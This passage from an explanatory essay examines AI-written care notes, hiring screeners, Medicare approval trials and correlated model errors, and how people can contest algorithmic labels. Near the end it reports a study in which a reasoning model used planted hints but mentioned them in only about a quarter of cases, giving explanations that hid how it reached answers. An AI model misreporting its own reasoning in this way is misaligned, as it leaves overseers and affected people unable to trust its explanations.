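An institution that stops using a tool usually leaves its old labels in place. In most cases where a tool had been in use, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that its owner had reconsidered past decisions. Employers did not review the job applications their software had rejected, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. Most owners paid no compensation either.

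Institutions have occasionally corrected many labels at once. After protests in 2020, British exam boards withdrew every A-level grade that an algorithm had adjusted and used teachers' assessments instead. In Idaho, a settlement guaranteed people the care budgets they had before a formula cut them. In both cases a replacement for the label already existed, which made a mass correction easy.

Michigan had no earlier decision to return to, so its staff had to review more than 60,000 findings. They left almost 19,000 in place, and some of the people in those cases had presumably committed fraud. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency still treated findings as final if nobody had appealed within 30 days, and was still taking money from some people's wages. The agency's review had covered findings without an appeal, so the people losing wages are probably those whose findings it upheld or never reviewed.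 Neither group can get a hearing on whether the finding was right.

Correcting the agency's file also does little about records elsewhere, as people in the Dutch fraud register discovered. Carr and Kohl both report that some of the people MiDAS accused still fail credit checks, but they rely on the same 2018 magazine article, so nobody knows how many are still affected. These records are unusually hard to dispute. Some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes because of the penalties. A credit bureau's record of such a bankruptcy is accurate even though the fraud finding behind it was false, so the right to have inaccurate data corrected doesn't help.

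## What changes when AI systems write judgments about people?

MiDAS and Robodebt each applied a fixed formula, so once lawyers understood the formula, they could show why thousands of its results were wrong. Offices are now adopting AI systems that are harder to challenge this way. A language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text, can write a page about a person that contains a dozen labels and no score. British social workers already file such pages. In the United States, employers and the public health insurance programme Medicare use AI to assess people's applications and requests, though the AI is not always a language model.

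### AI-written care records

An AI transcription tool records a conversation between a social worker and a client, turns it into text and can draft the document that goes on file. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local councils used one such tool in 2025. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that published a study of these tools in February 2026. For the study, researchers held 39 interviews across 17 councils, mostly with social workers who had used the tools.

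Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some interviewees had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. A few were working normal hours for the first time in years. Several felt they listened better when they didn't have to take notes.

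But the tools also produced false statements. In Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, a social worker recalls a draft that reported suicidal ideation, although the client had "at no point" talked about it. The social worker deleted the passage, but others had seen errors that stayed in. One described a child's file with wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat. Bruff mentioned a draft that focused on the weather or pets when the main point of the conversation was that the parents' arguments were distressing the child.

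Some social workers checked each draft line by line and saved no time, while others skimmed it for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. None of them thought errors were getting into their own records, but some had noticed errors in the records of colleagues, some of whom were presumably just as confident.

The interviews can't show how common such errors are, and councils' own trials rarely do either, because they mostly measure time saved. Parker accepts that the drafts, used responsibly, may be as good as or better than an overworked social worker's own notes. To test that, someone would have to compare both kinds of notes with recordings of the same conversations.

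The British government nevertheless wants wider use. On 20 November 2026 it published its first national guidance on AI in social care, which applies to England. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) describes the guidance as non-statutory. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), cites a pilot in Swindon in which an AI tool cut the time needed to write up an assessment from four hours to an hour and a half. The assessment conversation also became shorter, falling from 90 minutes to 30.

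The second figure is less reassuring than the first. A social work director in Scotland told the same webinar that taking notes by hand took up 30 to 40% of some complex meetings. If note-taking took up 40% of a 90-minute conversation, removing it would leave 54 minutes, not 30. The rest of the saving may have come from better preparation, but people may also have had less time to explain what they needed.

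### Errors that checking may miss

A social worker who held the conversation has a good chance of noticing an invented suicide risk, but a slight change of emphasis is much harder to notice. Researchers at the London School of Economics gave language models real case notes on 617 people to summarise, once with the person's own gender and once with the gender switched. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's health problems, using words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often in its summaries about men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared thousands of pairs of summaries, so no single summary would have looked wrong to the person checking it.

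Omissions from AI summaries are also hard to catch. The Disclosure and Barring Service keeps the British government's lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. In October 2026 it published a record of a new AI tool that summarizes the evidence in each case for the caseworker. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, reports that about 16 caseworkers use it for some 1,200 cases a month, which is three or four cases each per working day. The tool was still in a public test phase. Caseworkers must read the original evidence and make every decision themselves, and the service lists relying too heavily on the summaries as a risk.

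Each point in the summary links to the document it came from, and automated checks test whether the point follows from the passages the tool retrieved. But as Illingworth points out, these checks can't show whether the tool retrieved the right passages. If the tool misses the page on which a witness withdrew an accusation, or the page with the worst allegation, every sentence in the summary can still be accurate and every link can still work. The service has not published a figure for how often its summaries are right.

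Doctors have similar problems with the AI tools they use to write up appointments. Ontario's auditor general found that most of the tools approved for doctors produced inaccurate, incomplete or invented notes, according to the OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026). In England, the patients' organisation Healthwatch found tools that got drug names and diagnoses wrong, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

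### Medicare's treatment requests

Traditional Medicare has usually paid for treatment without requiring doctors to get approval first. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. According to CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the trial aims to reduce fraud, waste and abuse over six years through "technology-enabled" approval. Private companies use AI to review requests for selected treatments, such as certain nerve stimulators, but only a licensed clinician can refuse a request.

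CMS pays these companies a percentage of the money they save. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes this gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time rather than refuse more often, because CMS will monitor refusals and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the trial.

Whether that works depends on how often CMS catches a bad refusal and how much it then deducts. Suppose that a company keeps 10% of savings and wrongly refuses a $4,000 procedure, which earns it $400. If CMS detects one wrong refusal in twenty, it has to deduct at least $8,000 for each one it finds, or wrong refusals will pay on average. (These figures are invented.)

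The trial's future is uncertain. A House committee voted in September 2025 to block its funding, but Congress left the ban out of the spending law it passed in February 2026, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since issued a finding that makes repeal possible.

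### Two lawsuits over job applicants

Many large American companies use software from Workday to handle job applications. Derek Mobley says its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). He and other applicants are suing Workday for discrimination, which the company denies. On 22 June 2026 a federal judge dismissed part of the case but let the claims under California's anti-discrimination law continue. The applicants linked their claims to California by alleging that Workday designs and runs the tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

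The second lawsuit, against Eightfold AI, does not allege bias. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) summarises the complaint. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold collected data on more than a billion workers and scored applicants from 0 to 5, and that low-scoring applicants were rejected before any human saw their applications. They also say it attached descriptions such as "team player" and "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold denies taking data from social media.

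The plaintiffs argue that these assessments are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that governs credit files. The argument has some basis, because the Act's definition covers reports on a person's "character" and "personal characteristics" if an employer uses them in hiring. If the plaintiffs win, an employer would need an applicant's permission to obtain such a report, and would have to show her a copy before rejecting her because of it.

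She could also dispute what the report contained. A credit bureau must delete an entry that nobody can verify. This helps little with a late payment, because the lender usually confirms it, but nobody has a record that could confirm a label like "introvert". A court might decide that the rule doesn't apply to such opinions, but if it does apply, a written label could be easier to remove than a credit score.

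The Eightfold case moved from state to federal court in spring 2026. Both lawsuits were still under way on 1 October, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, and neither court has ruled on whether the software treated applicants lawfully.

### How a written judgment differs from a score

The makers of COMPAS chose re-arrest as a target outcome, so anyone with the data could count how many people with a score of 8 were later arrested. But a case note that describes a mother as "guarded when asked about the bruise" doesn't predict any particular event. Whether the child later came to harm wouldn't show whether the mother had been guarded or just tired.

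Such a judgment has no error rate of its own without a target outcome to compare it with. A supplier may quote an accuracy figure for its transcripts, but this usually counts every wrong word equally. If a tool drops the word "not" from "She has not thought about suicide" and gets the rest of a 3,000-word conversation right, its transcript is 99.97% accurate by this measure.

An office that has kept the recording can measure how often a note's factual statements are wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each note contains 40 such statements and that the tool gets 1% of them wrong, independently of one another. The share of notes with at least one error is then 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, the share falls to about 4%. In a council that files 10,000 notes a year, this would reduce the number of faulty notes from about 3,300 to 400, so it matters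 a great deal whether staff check for two minutes or line by line. The calculation leaves out descriptions like "guarded", because nobody can look up whether they were right.

A note also has no cut-off that a critic could examine or a court could order an agency to publish. The same model may describe one mother as "guarded" and another who behaves the same way as "tired". Its wording can change when the supplier updates the model or the council edits its template.

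The third difference is that an AI-written note reads like a professional's observation. A risk score looks like the output of a machine, and the five cautions in a Wisconsin pre-sentence report at least remind the judge of that. Once a social worker approves an AI-written note, it has the official signature on which, for Bourdieu, a label's authority rests. A program's guess can then end up on file as a social worker's judgment, the reverse of what could happen in Polish job centres, where a counsellor's judgment could be recorded as the result of a calculation.

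The next official therefore has less reason to question the note than to question a score. The social worker was in the room, much as Allegheny's staff had heard the phone call, and can compare the draft with what happened, but a judge who reads the note two years later can't. Bruff asked how much weight a court should give to AI-written records compared with ones that people wrote by hand, and the institute wants decision-makers to be able to identify the use of AI more easily. The institute also found that nobody had settled who is responsible if an AI error leads to a wrong decision about someone's care. For now social workers take on that responsibility, including for faults in models they can't test.

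People who might be the subject of such notes mostly care whether a human checks them. Meers, Leishman and Salter studied public attitudes to the tools in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026). At the webinar, Meers described an experiment that gave English carers one of three versions of a needs assessment: in the first, a social worker took notes by hand; in the second, an AI wrote a summary and a social worker checked it; in the third, an AI wrote the summary and no check was mentioned. The third version scored far worse on almost every measure of fairness. The checked AI summary did about as well as handwritten notes, and better on some measures, such as transparency, but worse on privacy. However, the carers could not verify the check, and in practice some checks last two minutes.

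### Ten employers and one model

Mobley's account of more than 100 rejections points to another problem. Even if hiring tools are fairly accurate, employers that use the same one may all wrongly reject the same person. Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model in the same way, they make the same mistakes, and the chance is 5%.

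| Good applicants (of 100,000) | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrongly rejected | 59,874 | 95,000 |
| Wrongly rejected by one to nine employers | 40,126 | 0 |
| Wrongly rejected by all ten | 0 | 5,000 |
| Total wrong rejections | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The total number of mistakes is the same in both columns. With the shared model, 95% of good applicants are never wrongly rejected, compared with about 60% when errors are independent. But the other 5% are rejected by all ten employers, which can keep them out of work, whereas a wrong rejection by only one of the ten is a nuisance. No employer could discover this from its own records, because an audit would find an error rate of 5% in either case.

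Even a little independence would help most of these people. If nine employers use the shared model and the tenth makes its own, equally fallible judgments, only 5% of 5%, or 250 of the 100,000, are rejected everywhere.

In real hiring, employers' errors are neither fully independent nor identical. Employers that buy the same software adjust it to their own jobs, and many also have recruiters review applications. Human errors were never fully independent either, since recruiters in different companies often share the same prejudices. American mortgage lenders have relied on nearly the same credit score for decades.

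Research suggests that AI systems' errors are correlated. *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial programs that classify text, images and speech. In every setting, all the available programs got some of the same cases wrong. When one program improved, it mostly corrected errors on cases that a rival already got right, so the people whom every program failed gained little.

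Buying a model from a different supplier may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had the most closely correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. One test involved screening job applications, but the study did not follow applicants, so it doesn't show how many people have been turned away by every employer.

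Employers can also lose. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when competing firms all adopt the same algorithm, the average quality of their hires can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. When one firm misjudges a good candidate, a rival can normally still hire them, but a rival using the same algorithm makes the same mistake.

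### Would a more capable model settle the matter?

Most of these worries would shrink if models improved until they were almost never wrong about anyone. How far they can improve depends partly on how predictable people's lives are. The best-known test of this is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. The challenge drew on a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth around 2000. 160 teams of researchers received nearly 13,000 facts about each family, up to the child's ninth birthday, and tried to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the household had been evicted.

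The organisers measured success on families whose results the teams had not seen, with a quantity called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average for everybody has an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 cuts the typical error by only about 11%, since √0.8 is about 0.89. If guessing the average grade is typically off by 0.70 grade points, the best model would typically be off by about 0.63. The winning models were also only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts.

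The models in that contest were far weaker than those of 2026, and later work has done better on other questions. In *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) adapted the design of language models to Danish government registers, treating each life as a sequence of dated events such as a new job or a diagnosis. Their model was clearly better than earlier methods at predicting which people between 35 and 65 would die within four years. The result isn't directly comparable with the American one, because the researchers had records on millions of people and predicted a different outcome.

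But even a better model can only use what somebody has recorded. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) went back to 40 of the American families for long interviews. In *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, they concluded that many life outcomes will stay hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms, partly because decisive events happen after the data end or never enter them. AI tools that record conversations could supply some of the missing information, but they would intrude considerably on people's privacy, and any estimate of how much they would add is still a forecast.

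If models became much more accurate, officials would be right to defer to them more, and fewer people would be wrongly labeled. But anyone still wrongly labeled would find it harder to convince others of the mistake. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 people for fraud. Everyone it flags wrongly objects, and so does one in ten of those it flags correctly.

| | Flags 80% correct | Flags 98% correct |
|---|---|---|
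| Wrongly flagged people, all of whom object | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged people who object anyway | 80 | 98 |
| Objections in total | 280 | 118 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 71% | 17% |

Officials should expect an objection to be true when they use the weaker tool and false when they use the better one. With the better tool, they will be right five times in six, but they can't tell the 20 people who are telling the truth from the 98 who aren't. An office may also decide that so few errors no longer justify an appeals department.

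The weaker tool is still worse, since it harms ten times as many people. The better tool also leaves the office with fewer than half as many objections, so the office could review each one more carefully than before if it keeps enough staff on the work. The calculation also depends on knowing what share of flags are correct. We have that figure for fraud, but not for labels such as "guarded" or "team player".

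### What AI could do for the person on file

AI may also weaken bad labels, and some evidence supports this. Many of the older failures happened because officials, such as Polish job counsellors and the Illinois parole staff, had too little time for each person. A language model can read a whole file in seconds and point to the page that contradicts the summary on the front. In a small trial in South Korea, four social workers used an AI note-taking tool with older people for two weeks. *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, by Joung, Nam and colleagues, reports that the tool brought up information the social workers had missed during their interviews. British social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute something similar. The child protection trial that reduced injuries is also encouraging, although its program condensed each family's history into a score.

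A recording can also help the labelled person. In the past, a client who insisted that she had never mentioned suicide had only her word against a professional's note. Now she can prove it if the council still has the recording or full transcript and she can get it. This puts her in a stronger position than most people who contest a label.

Researchers can also test a model in ways that they can't test a person. The London team reran the same case notes thousands of times with only the gender changed, and found a bias in one model but not in another. A caseworker given the same notes twice would remember the first assessment. A council could use this method to choose its supplier, but according to Parker, councils have no detailed information on how the available tools compare for bias or accuracy.

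A language model can also give reasons, which a credit score can't. The reasons are most useful when they point to evidence, as the links in the barring service's summaries do, because a caseworker or the accused person can open the document and disagree. A model's account of its own thinking is less reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints to the answer into test questions and picked out the cases in which a model had used the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only about a quarter of those cases. Newer models may do better or worse, but a fluent explanation on its own is weak evidence of how a system reached a judgment. (Human officials also give reasons that are not their real ones.)

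AI might be able to trace copied errors, but this is still a forecast. In the Dutch example, where one fraud flag appeared in four databases, a program with access to all four could detect that every entry goes back to a single unchecked tax return and alert each office. This would work only if someone had recorded where each entry came from. The same ability could also spread errors faster. The government's announcement recommends AI for searching complex case histories, and a search tool that finds an invented suicide risk in an old note may put it at the top of a new summary.

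There is better evidence that AI helps people complain. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin studied more than a million complaints to the CFPB, an American financial regulator. Complaints apparently written with a language model became much more common after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and companies were more likely to grant them relief. People who use such tools may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also ran experiments, in which participants found complaints edited by a model clearer and more persuasive than the unedited versions.

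Cheap help with appeals could matter a lot where few people appeal and most who do succeed. The health policy organisation KFF found that in 2023 the private plans within Medicare, which are separate from the WISeR trial, refused 3.2 million requests for approval. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and the plans reversed about 82% of those they reconsidered. The other 2.8 million cases were probably weaker on average. But if all of them had been appealed and even a quarter had succeeded, the plans would have granted 700,000 more requests that year.

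Cheaper appeals will also bring more bad ones, a risk that the CFPB's new warning notices are meant to reduce. An insurer could respond by using a model to answer appeals, and its program and the patient's would then exchange letters at almost no cost to either side. Any prediction of the outcome would be a guess, but a patient with a strong record would probably gain from having every document read and cited, as long as somebody at the insurer has the time and authority to reverse the refusal.

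People can't use AI to contest labels they don't know about. The Eightfold plaintiffs say they never saw the reports on them, and an applicant who receives only a rejection has no report to show an AI assistant. British councils could disclose their use of transcription tools in the government's register of algorithms, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends and as the barring service did with its summary tool. An entry would show only that a council uses such a tool, so a client would still have to request her file to find out what the tool had written about her.
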